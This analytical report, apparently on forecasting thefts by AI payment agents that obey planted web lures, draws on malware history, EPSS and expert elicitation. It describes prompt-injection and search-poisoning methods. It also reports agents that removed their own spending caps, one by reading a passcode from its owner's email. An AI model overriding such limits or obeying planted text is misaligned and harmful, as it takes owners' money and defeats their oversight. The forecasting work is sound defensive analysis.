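The Pix case is good evidence of how fast a regulator can respond, since less than 11 months passed between the launch and the limit. It is poor evidence of how crime grows with use, because a simple count of kidnappings before and after the launch would not isolate the effect of Pix. Kidnappings for money already existed, and the pandemic kept many people at home during the service's first months.

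The waiting period may be the most useful part for agents. In the Cornell Tech and Yale experiment described earlier, an agent removed its own spending cap by reading a passcode from its owner's email. A day's delay would have given the owner time to notice the request, though the agent could still have made it.

### Forecasting attacks on the Mac

For years, Mac users had little trouble with malware. MIT Technology Review (2004) gave two reasons: Apple's system was better built than Windows, and criminals had little to gain from a program that could infect only about 4% of computers. The security company Symantec began warning in 2005 that the growing number of Mac users would attract attackers, its research manager recalled in InternetNews' *Malware Threatens Mac Users* (2008). When the Mac's share was about 5%, a McAfee researcher quoted in ITPro's *Absence of OS X malware baffles security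 experts* had expected more malware than there was.

Adam O'Donnell, a security researcher, turned the argument about market share into a forecast. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to estimate when attacks on Macs would begin to pay. Andy Greenberg's 2012 article for Forbes, reproduced by MacSurfer, sets out the calculation. Let f be the share of computers that are not Macs, and v the value to a criminal of infecting one computer. O'Donnell assumed that all the other computers ran antivirus software that stopped 80% of new malware, and that no Macs did. Attacking Macs becomes as profitable as attacking the rest when

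(1 − 0.8)fv = (1 − f)v

The value v cancels, leaving f = 5/6. Macs should therefore become attractive targets once they make up a sixth of all computers, or 16.7%.

Flashback, the first very large Mac outbreak, peaked in April 2012 at about 700,000 infected machines. ;login:'s *Musings* (2012) put the Mac's share at about 11%, well short of O'Donnell's threshold. He told Greenberg that antivirus software had turned out to be better than he had assumed, which made Windows a less attractive target. With a the share of attacks that antivirus software stops, the threshold for the Mac's share becomes

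(1 − a)/(2 − a)

Greenberg used the worst result from a recent test of antivirus products, 93%, and got a threshold of 6.5%.

This correction replaces a forecast that was too late with one that would have been more than four years too early, because the Mac already had 8.1% of the market in the third quarter of 2007 and 6.1% in the fourth, according to InternetNews. The best product in the same test stopped 99.7% of the samples, which would put the threshold at 0.3%. Plausible detection rates can therefore move the threshold from 17% to below 1%, a range too wide for the model to give a useful date.

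The other input, the Mac's market share, was also uncertain. Engadget (2011) cited counts of visits to popular websites that put it between 11.7% and 17.6% in the United States, Canada and several European countries. An attacker interested mainly in those countries might have concluded that the Mac was close to O'Donnell's threshold or had already passed it.

O'Donnell acknowledged that his model left out the effort of learning to attack a new system. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* quoted a researcher who thought this effort kept attacks few, because criminals could buy tools for attacking Windows but had to build their own for the Mac. But Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* described a ready-made kit for Mac attacks and quoted O'Donnell as saying that people were "testing the waters". Two contacts also told the editor of ;login:, off the record, that an underground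 market was active. The kit probably went on sale before Flashback, and if so, it was a better warning than the Mac's market share.

Some researchers rejected the idea that malware follows market share. SensePost's *Apple vs Microsoft as a malware target.. stop saying market share* pointed out that the Code Red and Nimda worms had spread through Microsoft's web server software, which did not lead its market at the time. A researcher writing in SecurityBrief UK accepted that attackers follow money but doubted that game theory could justify a figure as exact as one sixth.

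Flashback also depended on an ordinary maintenance failure. It exploited a flaw in Java, a widely used programming platform, that Apple left unpatched for 48 days after Oracle, Java's owner, released a fix. Without that delay, the outbreak might have been much smaller, whatever the Mac's market share. After Flashback spread, Apple issued several updates in quick succession that removed it and stopped Java from running automatically.

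Kaspersky had counted almost no malicious programs for the Mac in 2003 and about 250 by April 2012. At the end of 2014 the number was still rising but remained well below the number for Windows, according to Kaspersky figures repeated by iphonewalle (2014). Kaspersky sells antivirus software, so it had no obvious reason to understate the threat.

O'Donnell's reasoning can be adapted to agents. Suppose agents handle a share g of online purchases, a scam page succeeds against a fraction s of the agents that visit it, and the same effort spent on deceiving people succeeds with a fraction h. Attackers should prefer agents when sg is greater than h(1 − g), which means when g is greater than

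h/(s + h)

If scams work on 5% of agents and 1% of people, the threshold is again one sixth of orders, but it falls to 2% if scams work on only 0.1% of people. Both estimates of agents' share of orders around Black Friday 2026 were well under 1%, so on either assumption most criminals should still prefer to deceive people.

But the equation assumes that attackers must choose between targets. Someone writing malware in 2008 needed different code for each system, whereas the same fake licence page targeted both humans and agents. Adding hidden text to an existing scam costs almost nothing, so it can meet the break-even condition long before agents are the better target. The threshold is more useful for predicting when criminals will build scams for agents alone.

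### Traffic recorded for later

An attacker can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until a quantum computer is powerful enough to break the encryption. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The attacker prepares before the attack is possible, as with lures planted before agents can pay, but is waiting for a technical capability rather than a permission.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of when to worry. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until a suitable quantum computer exists. Some secrets will be exposed if

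x + y > z

Suppose data must stay secret for 10 years, replacing the encryption takes five years, and a computer that can break the current encryption is 12 years away. Messages sent in the first two years will no longer need to be secret by the time an attacker can read them, but messages sent in the next three years still will. Upgrading the encryption later cannot protect copies that an attacker already holds.

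Governments and companies have acted on a forecast of harm from quantum computers. Waiting for recorded losses would be useless, because copying encrypted traffic leaves no trace and the harm comes years later. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers in August 2024. This is at least one precedent for paying for defences before any victim can be identified.

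The comparison can overstate the danger of old lures. An attacker already has the recorded message, but a planted page is no use to the attacker unless an agent with the right permission visits it, and its host can take it down. Agents' owners can also wait to grant a permission until the defences are ready, while defenders have no way to delay a quantum computer that someone else is building.

### How soon, and in what proportion

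Criminals responded fastest where they could use skills they already had. Pickpockets knew how to steal cards and kidnappers knew how to threaten people, so new payment methods raised their takings within months. But attackers had to learn to write Mac malware, and seven years passed between Symantec's warning and Flashback.

Harm from payment agents will probably come nearer to the fast end of the range. Criminals already run fake shops and send fake invoices, and language models follow instructions in plain English. It is therefore more plausible that harm will follow within months of a large vendor allowing unattended payments than after seven years. The argument is weaker for attacks that take longer to develop because they require detailed knowledge of one agent's tools.

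An exponent can show whether harm grows in proportion to exposure. If fraud grows in line with spending raised to the power k, then k = 1 means that the two grow in proportion, and a k below 1 means that fraud grows more slowly than spending. Contactless fraud rose about 6.2-fold between 2016 and 2024. The 2024 rate of 1.3p of fraud per £100 spent implies spending of about £330 billion that year, some 13 times the 2016 figure. Dividing the logarithm of 6.2 by the logarithm of 13 gives a k of about 0.7. The increases from 2015 to 2016 imply a k of 0.8, and those between the first halves of 2018 and 2022 imply about 0.5.

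With k at 0.7, a hundredfold increase in exposure would increase losses 25-fold. In the earlier example, where attackers planted more lures as agents' budgets grew, losses rose a thousandfold, equivalent to a k of 1.5. The contactless figures show that losses can grow more slowly than use for most of a decade, at least while safeguards keep improving. They do not refute the earlier example, because a thief has to steal each card separately and more spending per card does not make stealing easier.

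The Mac's history looks more like the steeper case. Its market share nearly tripled between 2004 and 2012, while malware went from almost nothing to an outbreak affecting 700,000 machines. No exponent fits a series that starts so close to zero. A forecaster watching Macs in 2010 would have seen years of low figures and had little warning of the jump.

These cases are too few to say how often companies and regulators tighten limits after harm rises, but the responses differed with how visible the harm was. Brazil imposed a cap within a year, after violent crimes that the public could easily see. Apple restricted Java within weeks of an outbreak that made international news. Britain has never lowered its contactless limit, although contactless fraud has risen more than fifteenfold since 2015. Each theft was small, banks refunded most victims, and the industry tightened its checks on cancelled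 cards instead. Small thefts from agents could likewise continue for years without anyone withdrawing a permission, especially if banks absorb the cost.

### Where agents differ

Flashback is a better comparison than contactless card theft, because one flaw exposed every Mac that had the vulnerable version of Java. Similarly, a lure on a web page that works on a popular model can take money from every agent that uses the model and reads the page, with no further effort from the attacker. A thief who steals a contactless card can spend a few hundred pounds and must then steal another.

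Shared weaknesses also make past averages less reliable. British banks record hundreds of thousands of separate thefts a year, so the rate of contactless fraud changes slowly. Losses from agents that share a model can occur all at once, so a forecast based on contactless fraud might get the average right and still badly underestimate the chance of a month with very high losses.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for all its customers at once. It can add a filter or suspend payments within hours, whereas Apple had to distribute an update and wait for people to install it. This advantage is smaller for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their developers cannot change the copies already in use.

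A fix for a model is also less complete than a fix for Java. Apple could close the hole that Flashback used, but retraining usually only makes a model less likely to obey lures. Some of the attacks from Gray Swan's competition still worked on a newer Gemini model. Removing an agent's authority to pay is a more certain fix, but it also stops the purchases that customers wanted.

A fast central fix does little to limit harm if the vendor is slow to learn that it needs one. Suppose a lure persuades 200 agents a day to pay $3 each. If the first customer complains after 48 days and the vendor blocks the lure within a day, the attacker collects about $29,000, nearly all of it before the complaint.

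## Expert judgement and statistical prediction systems

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates each day how likely it is that someone will try to exploit a published software flaw in the next 30 days, and it learns from the results. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores for free, and the company Empirical Security builds the model. There is no comparable record of attacks for AI agents, so anyone forecasting incidents involving them also has to rely on expert judgement.

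### How EPSS works

Companies typically fix about 15.5% of their open security flaws in a month, according to research cited in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), so they have to choose which to fix first. Many choose by severity, using a 0-to-10 score called CVSS, but severity is a poor predictor of which flaws attackers will exploit.

The third version of EPSS, which Jacobs and colleagues describe, used 1,477 inputs for each flaw, 1,096 of which identified the software's vendor. Others covered the type of weakness, the words in its description, its age, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone had published code to exploit it. The inputs about published exploit code were the most influential group. The model combines many decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones.

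The outcome data for the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) came from four organisations whose sensors watch for attacks on networks around the world. Over six and a half years they produced 6.4 million records, each showing that someone had tried to exploit a particular flaw on a particular day. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* explains that attacks come in bursts, so an undated report that attackers have used a flaw doesn't show whether they are still using it. Dates also let the developers test the model fairly, by training it on 12 months of data and checking its forecasts against two later months.

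An EPSS score of 10% means a 10% chance that a sensor somewhere will record an attempted attack. It doesn't predict whether the attempt will succeed or which company will face it. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS also doesn't account for a company's defences or the damage an attack would do. For agents, the nearest equivalent would be a forecast of whether attackers will plant a lure, which is several steps short of a forecast of losses.

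### How well it performs

Empirical Security released the fifth version of EPSS on 15 June 2026, covering more than 318,000 flaws. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports how well it ranks attacked flaws above the rest, on a scale where a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing about 0.025. The fifth version scored 0.633, and the fourth scored 0.514 on the same data. The third version scored 0.779 in 2023 on what appears to be the same measure, but the later scores don't show that EPSS has become worse, because the 2023 test used a different month and different sources. *Introducing EPSS v4* explains that the company later added malware activity and detections on individual computers.

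*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) is an outside test of the fourth version of EPSS. It supposes that a team can examine only 5% of new flaws, chosen 30 days after publication, and checks which flaws the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days. CISA later listed 40 of the flaws published between mid-March and December 2025. Choosing by EPSS caught 16 of them, choosing by severity caught five, and random choice would have caught about two. Of the 11 listed for the first quarter of 2026, EPSS caught three, severity caught four, and random choice would have caught fewer than one.

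The test was hard because Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded the 92 flaws from 2025 that CISA had already listed when the imaginary team made its choice. A CISA listing is also a different outcome from the one EPSS predicts. Still, the small numbers show how hard it is to evaluate a forecasting system when the outcome is rare, even with tens of thousands of flaws to study.

How rare exploitation is depends on what counts as exploitation and over what period.

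| Source | Flaws | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | 192,035 published by the end of 2022 | Any recorded attempt in six and a half years | 6.4% |
| Jacobs and colleagues | The same flaws | Any recorded attempt in December 2022 | About 4% |
| FIRST | 139,473 with a severity score in October 2023 | Any recorded attempt within 30 days | 2.8% |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo | 38,368 published in 2025 | CISA listing in the 180 days after the choice | 0.10% |
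| Martinuz and Ceravolo | 15,141 published in early 2026 | CISA listing in the 180 days after the choice | 0.07% |

Rare outcomes can also make a forecast look better than it is. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Jacobs and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.0162 for EPSS and call it very low. But someone who gave every flaw the same 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. EPSS reduced that error by about 60%, which is a real achievement, but much of its apparent accuracy comes from attackers ignoring most flaws. If one agent in 1,000 suffered an incident each month, a forecaster who gave every agent a 0.1% chance would score 0.001 without knowing anything about which agents were at risk.

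### Spikes before a flaw is public

GreyNoise, one of the companies whose sensors supplied data for EPSS, looked for warnings that come before a flaw is announced. Its July 2025 study counted 216 spikes in attacks and scanning aimed at firewalls and similar devices at the edge of company networks (GreyNoise, 2025). After 80% of them, a new flaw in the same technology became public within six weeks, and after 50%, within three weeks.

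Those percentages mean little unless we know how often new flaws appear anyway. If flaws appeared at random, once every four weeks on average, the chance of at least one in the next six weeks would be 1 − e^(−6/4), or 78%, and the chance of at least one in the next three weeks would be 53%. Spikes with no predictive value could therefore have produced almost the same results. GreyNoise also found the pattern in products from only eight vendors and filtered out ambiguous cases, which could have raised the percentages.

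A second study, released by GreyNoise (2026) in April, did compare its results with chance. It covered 104 surges in attacker activity aimed at 18 vendors' products over 103 days. About half came within three weeks before the vendor disclosed a flaw, 36% more than expected by chance, according to SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures*. If that is a relative increase, chance would account for about 38 of the roughly 52 matches, leaving 14 that might be real warnings. Some matches also overlap, as GreyNoise linked 68 surges to only 33 flaws, and eight surges preceded a single Cisco flaw. GreyNoise sells this kind of data, but it advised readers to treat the patterns as "hypotheses worth investigating, not as validated detection logic".

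The same check would matter for agents. If lures that named a particular shopping agent's tools appeared in the month before most thefts, a forecaster would still need to know how often such lures appeared in months without a theft.

### What a similar system for agents would need

EPSS depends on a shared catalogue that gives each flaw its own number. A system for agents would need an equally clear unit, such as one product with one permission under one approval setting. ChatGPT Wallet with approval for each purchase would be a separate unit from the same wallet with a monthly limit. For each unit, the system would need a dated history of the model in use, the vendor's default settings and the number of tasks performed.

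It would also need sensors. To measure how often agents encounter lures, security companies could run decoy agents that browse the web, read email and sort GitHub issues like real agents, but have no money in their payment accounts. A decoy that looked only for known phrases would probably miss a page like the fake licence offer. The sensors behind EPSS have the same weakness, because they can detect only the attacks that someone has programmed them to recognise. Recording every payment a decoy attempts would catch more lures, provided some of the decoys ran on models that are easy to fool.

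Data on losses would have to come from vendors and payment companies, because a model trained only on public reports would learn to predict which losses become public. Even with good reporting, there may be too few losses to train a model. If the system covered 50 units, each with a 1% chance of an incident in any month, it would make 600 forecasts a year, and about six incidents would occur. If only 5% of incidents were recorded, the data would include about one every three years. By contrast, EPSS's sensors recorded attacks on almost 8,000 different flaws in December 2022 alone. A statistical model of attempts against agents will therefore probably be possible long before a model of losses. Forecasters could combine the output of the attempt model with laboratory compliance rates and tests of safeguards.

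Publishing the forecasts could also change the outcome. Jacobs and colleagues note that attackers might switch to flaws with low EPSS scores, although they knew of no evidence that this had happened. An agent's users might respond too. If they stopped checking its purchases because it had a low risk score, the score would soon be too low.

### Turning test results into risk estimates

Where outcome data are missing, researchers can use a fixed procedure to collect estimates from experts. SaferAI has done this for cyber attacks in which criminals use AI models as tools. Its studies don't cover agents that obey lures, but they face the same difficulty of estimating real-world harm from test scores.

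In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot on a single step of an attack, in which criminals who have already gained access to a large company try to create and install working malware. The researchers told experts that the criminals' chance of success was 25% without AI. They then presented five hacking puzzles from a test called Cybench, which had taken the fastest human teams from seven minutes to five and a half hours to solve. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest the criminals' AI model could solve.

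The experts first made estimates alone, then saw and discussed their colleagues' answers, and then gave revised estimates. The discussion was meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and the researchers averaged the final estimates instead of asking the experts to agree. On the first puzzle, one expert lowered their estimate from 75% to 30% after the discussion.

The experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. They worked in two separate groups, whose estimates ended up far apart. On the fourth puzzle, one group's final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60%, while the other's were both 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that tidy puzzles reveal little about the messy work of attacking a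 real company, so further puzzles would not settle the disagreement.

Only seven experts answered throughout the pilot, two misread the question, and they had 15 minutes for each puzzle. The split is still a useful warning, because a study with only one of the groups would have misleadingly suggested agreement. Experts on agents could split in the same way over whether a contest like Gray Swan's provides much evidence about ordinary thieves.

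SaferAI's later and larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covered nine kinds of attack. For one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, nine experts estimated each uncertain factor at several levels of AI ability. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, led a discussion before the experts' second round of estimates.

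The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Some experts showed less confidence, by giving wider ranges, when their answers were far from the group's average, but others barely did. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the starting figure for the same factor without AI, possibly because the expert had overlooked that figure.

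For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts. On the ransomware case, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the researchers multiplied the probabilities and quantities together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

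AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases. The two decreases may be partly artificial, because the language model tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which cut off some of the most damaging possibilities. The researchers call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The estimates would also be hard to disprove, because nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without AI.

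*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests whether language models can replace panels of human experts, which are too slow and expensive for many uses. It compares the models' estimates with human experts' answers and with published test results. A close match with the test results would show that language models can predict how well AI systems do on tests. Such predictions are easier to check than predictions of losses.

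Expert judgement about agent incidents is likely to be weakest where forecasters need it most. Laboratories can measure compliance rates, but exposure is an open-ended quantity, like the number of attackers. The encounter rate is a probability, but it is not much easier to estimate. Estimates of 0.001% and 0.1% look close together on a scale from 0% to 100%, yet they imply a hundredfold difference in incidents. Researchers should therefore ask experts to give such rates as "one in how many tasks". They could also include questions that will soon have answers, such as agents' share of orders in Forter's next report, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them.

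### How adoption forecasts have done

Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32% on a difficult mathematics test by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

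These misses are not independent. One unexpectedly fast period of progress could have raised both test scores and revenue, so the record is closer to one large surprise than to dozens of small ones, and it does not by itself justify raising every forecast about agents.

Revenue also doesn't measure what agents are permitted to do. Anthropic could double its revenue from programmers without any more agents being allowed to make payments. A vendor could also multiply its existing customers' exposure to harm by dropping the confirmation step, and earn nothing extra. OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly in the months when it launched and then withdrew Instant Checkout.

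In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a reason to expect such gaps. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. This is compatible with Todd's findings, since companies can pay for AI long before they reorganise their work around it. It also fits the evidence on payments, where banks, shops and card networks all have to cooperate.

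The argument that institutions change slowly is less reassuring about a permission that one company controls. Meta's Muse, for example, could buy through shops' ordinary checkout pages without waiting for the shops to adopt a new protocol. Slow institutions are a good reason to expect change to be slow on average, but a sudden jump is still possible.

Todd's finding about company leaders is also relevant, because some of the boldest forecasts of agents' purchases come from industry. Accenture Song's chief executive suggested a 10% share for next year, which is specific enough to check once someone decides which purchases count.

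### Published forecasts of incidents

Forecasts of agent incidents are harder to score. Simon Willison's prediction of a major breach within six months had a deadline but no definition of "major". The tampered release of Cline's software came within about two weeks of that deadline, either before or after it, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it counted as major.

The accounts of Willison's earlier predictions also give no probabilities. Six failed forecasts in three years would be a poor record if he had given each an 80% chance, with a Brier score of 0.64 compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. But if he had given each a 20% chance, six failures in a row would be unsurprising, with a probability of about 26%.

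The analyst firm Forrester predicted in *Predictions 2026* (2025) that an AI agent deployment would cause a publicly disclosed breach in 2026 and that employees would be dismissed as a result. The Cline case arguably satisfies the first part. The dismissals are difficult to check because companies rarely announce whom they have dismissed over a security failure. A prediction of at least one breach also gives little indication of how common breaches will be. If the expected number of publicly disclosed breaches is three a year, the chance of at least one is 95%, so the prediction would probably come true whether the expected number was three or 300.

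The analyst firm Gartner predicted in *Gartner Unveils Top Predictions for IT Organizations and Users in 2025 and Beyond* (2024) that by 2028, 25% of corporate breaches would be traced to abuse of AI agents. Scoring this prediction would require a count of all corporate breaches and a reliable way to establish their causes. If agents caused 25% of breaches but investigators identified only half of those cases, the measured share would be 12.5% and the prediction would seem to have failed. "Abuse" is also ambiguous, since it could include an employee misusing an agent as well as an attacker luring one into causing harm.

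A forecast that others could score would specify its data source and dates. For example, a forecaster could estimate how many incidents from 2027 the AI Incident Database will list by 30 June 2028, counting only those in which an agent obeyed planted text and sent away money or secrets. The six-month delay would allow for late entries. The forecaster would give probabilities for ranges such as none, one to three, four to ten, and more than ten, and would name someone to decide unclear cases like the second Bankr theft.

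This would test a forecast of recorded incidents, which could be right by accident if the forecaster overestimated the true number of incidents and underestimated the share that would be detected. Separate questions about each factor would help reveal such errors. For example, one could ask whether OpenAI will, by the end of June 2027, let Wallet users set a spending limit instead of approving each purchase. The answer would be known a year before the count of incidents, and it would show whether the forecaster had been wrong about the permission or about what thieves do with it.

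## Combining the evidence into a forecast

The worked forecast in this section estimates how many times a year a lure will make an agent send money without anyone approving the payment. All its inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for payment agents.

| Illustrative input | Value |
|---|---|
| Permissions stay narrow | 70% chance, with 10 million unattended purchases in the year |
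| Permissions open widely | 30% chance, with 1 billion unattended purchases |
| Encounter rate | 2 per million purchases |
| Compliance rate | 2% |
| Share stopped by safeguards | 50% |

Agents would make a billion purchases if about 7% of ChatGPT's weekly users let an agent make one unapproved purchase a month. The forecast counts each purchase as one task. This leaves out tasks in which an agent could have paid but didn't, so its estimate of exposure is probably too low.

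An agent would face roughly this encounter rate if it read seven items per task and each was as likely to contain an attack as the average item in Nakibly and Babo's GitHub data. The rate is about 24 times what the data-theft lures in Common Crawl imply for an agent that reads ten random pages. A higher rate seems reasonable because the Common Crawl count had no category for payment lures, and shopping agents don't choose pages at random.

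A forecaster who uses a compliance rate of 2% assumes that fairly resistant models handle most purchases. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of injection tests for agents, reported that attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs when a language model judged the results and 15.4% when fixed rules were used. Newer or more capable models did not always do better. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. A forecaster could therefore also defend a compliance rate of about 20%.

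The figure for safeguards is the closest to a guess. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an external monitor that cut successful attacks by slightly more than half, from 38.7% to 16.5%, on the hardest of four benchmarks. But some agents in the experiment that PYMNTS covered removed their own spending caps.

If permissions stay narrow, agents will read 20 lures during the year. They will obey an average of 0.4 of them, and 0.2 payments will get past the safeguards. If permissions open widely, the expected number of incidents is 20. The average across the two scenarios is

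0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.14

If incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

0.7 × (1 − e^(−0.2)) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−20)) ≈ 43%

### The average and the most likely outcome

The average is about six incidents, but the most likely number is zero, with a probability of 57%. The probability of exactly six is about one in 18,000, because the number will probably be zero or one if permissions stay narrow, and between about 11 and 29 if they open widely.

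An insurer covering many such risks could set prices from the average, but a regulator who wants to know whether to expect a case this year needs the 43%. A forecaster should publish both, along with the results for each permission scenario.

The 43% also depends on incidents being independent, which they won't be if many agents share a model. If each successful lure caught ten agents at once, the average would still be about six, but the chance of at least one incident would fall to 27%.

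### How much the encounter rate matters

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Expected incidents, narrow | Expected incidents, wide | Weighted average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 20 | 6 | 43% |
| Encounter rate of 200 per million | 20 | 2,000 | 614 | Almost 100% |
| Compliance rate of 20% | 2 | 200 | 61 | 91% |
| Compliance rate of 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 307 | Almost 100% |
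| Safeguards stop 95% | 0.02 | 2 | 0.6 | 27% |
| 60% chance that permissions open widely | 0.2 | 20 | 12 | 67% |

A hundredfold rise in the encounter rate, from 2 to 200 per million purchases, would add more incidents than any possible rise in the compliance rate, which can increase at most fiftyfold, from 2% to 100%. Even then, only one purchase in 5,000 would lead an agent to a lure. Researchers have published far more about compliance, which is easier to test. Compliance matters more for reducing incidents, since a model that never obeyed lures would cause none, however often it encountered them.

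Poisoned search results are one way the encounter rate could rise that far. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that search the web and write reports. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, the same few Reddit threads, videos and other user-written pages kept appearing in the results. The researchers then altered what the agents' searches returned, without changing the live web. Adding as few as 13 words to one frequently used page could lead agents to retrieve the planted text in 57% to 76% of runs on that page's topic.

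If shopping agents relied on a few pages in the same way, and 60% of those working on a poisoned topic read the planted text, attackers could produce an encounter rate of 200 per million tasks by poisoning topics that cover only one task in 3,000. The planted text in the experiment promoted invented products and businesses instead of telling agents to pay, so the experiment is evidence about how often agents encounter planted text, but not about how often theft follows.

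Other studies of AI search give reasons to expect a higher rate. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries and found that AI search engines favoured less popular sites than Google and Bing did. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections were more common outside the most popular domains. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* found that seven AI search products frequently gave malicious addresses even for harmless queries, although a malicious site does not necessarily contain a lure.

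There is also evidence against a rise of this size. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* describes a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of conventional attempts to manipulate search rankings. Methods designed for AI search doubled the rate at which manipulated content got through, far less than a hundredfold increase. Websites can also respond to attacks. After early publicity about the Reddit attack, moderators of a forum on medical supplements realised their forum was a target and changed their practices.

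Agents that encounter more planted instructions don't always obey more of them. *SearchInject* (2026) confirmed no case in which either of two small models obeyed, even though all 104 planted texts reached the top five search results when no defence was in place. The models may have lacked the skill to obey, since some of the instructions asked for text in a cipher and the models answered only 38% to 52% of ordinary questions correctly.

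A hundredfold rise in the encounter rate is therefore possible but not the most likely outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a rate of 200 per million and an 80% chance to two per million, whatever happens to permissions. The chance of at least one incident rises only from 43% to 54%, but the average number of incidents rises from six to 128. Wide permissions combined with the higher encounter rate account for about 94% of that average, though the combination has a probability of only 6%. If attackers plant more lures when more agents can pay, the combination is more likely than that.

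### After a year with no recorded loss

Suppose permissions stay narrow for a year and no hijacked payment enters the records. If 5% of incidents are detected, the expected number of recorded incidents was 0.01 at the lower encounter rate and one at the higher rate. The quiet year favours the lower rate by a factor of

e^(−0.01) ÷ e^(−1) ≈ 2.7

The quiet year reduces the probability of the higher rate from 20% to 8.5%. If a large vendor then allowed a billion unattended purchases, the forecaster should expect an average of about 188 incidents. Someone who took the quiet year as proof of the lower rate would expect only 20.

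One recorded loss would be much stronger evidence. If the loss was real, it would favour the higher rate by a factor of about 37 and raise that rate's probability from 20% to 90%. But as described earlier, OECD's automated monitor recorded financial losses from the fake licence page although only sandbox payments were known. If false entries like this appeared once every ten years on average, whatever the encounter rate, one unchecked entry would favour the higher rate by a factor of only 3.7 and raise its probability to 48%. Spending an afternoon checking the original report could therefore be more useful than collecting another year of data.

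Better detection would help even more. If 30% of incidents were detected, one year with no detected incidents would favour the lower rate by a factor of about 380. At 5% detection, reaching that factor would take six such years.

### Ranking the leading indicators

An indicator is most useful if it is likely to change the forecast substantially while there is still time to act. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find such indicators for a very different question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters, turned the events the interviewees mentioned into 75 questions, and ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on how far an event would move a forecast and how likely the event is.

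Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use a common version of the formula:

value of information = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

Here p is the current probability of the outcome and q is the probability that the indicator event occurs. The forecast becomes p₁ if it occurs and p₀ if it doesn't. H measures uncertainty in bits:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

It is greatest when x is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain.

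In the forecast with an uncertain encounter rate, the probability of at least one incident is 54%. Learning that permissions will open widely would raise it to almost 100%, and learning that they will stay narrow would lower it to 35%. Permissions have a 30% chance of opening widely, so learning which will happen is worth about 0.34 bits. Learning which of the two encounter rates is correct is worth 0.21 bits.

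Watching for a dramatic but unlikely event is worth much less. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for targeting agents. Suppose there is a 2% chance that researchers will find a working kit for robbing one popular wallet, and that this would raise the forecast to 95%. Watching for the kit provides only 0.012 bits of information on average. Finding it would move the forecast almost as far as a wide opening of permissions would, so a ranking based only on the strength of the evidence would put the two close together.

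The order of importance also depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. The average number of incidents would rise from 128 to about 416 if the forecaster learned that permissions would be wide, and to 614 if they learned that the encounter rate would be the higher one. The encounter rate is therefore slightly more important for predicting the number of incidents.

The formula leaves out timing, so the ranking below also reflects how early each indicator is likely to appear. The ranking is a judgement based on the evidence in earlier sections.

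| Indicator, from most to least useful | How much it should move the forecast | How early it comes |
|---|---|---|
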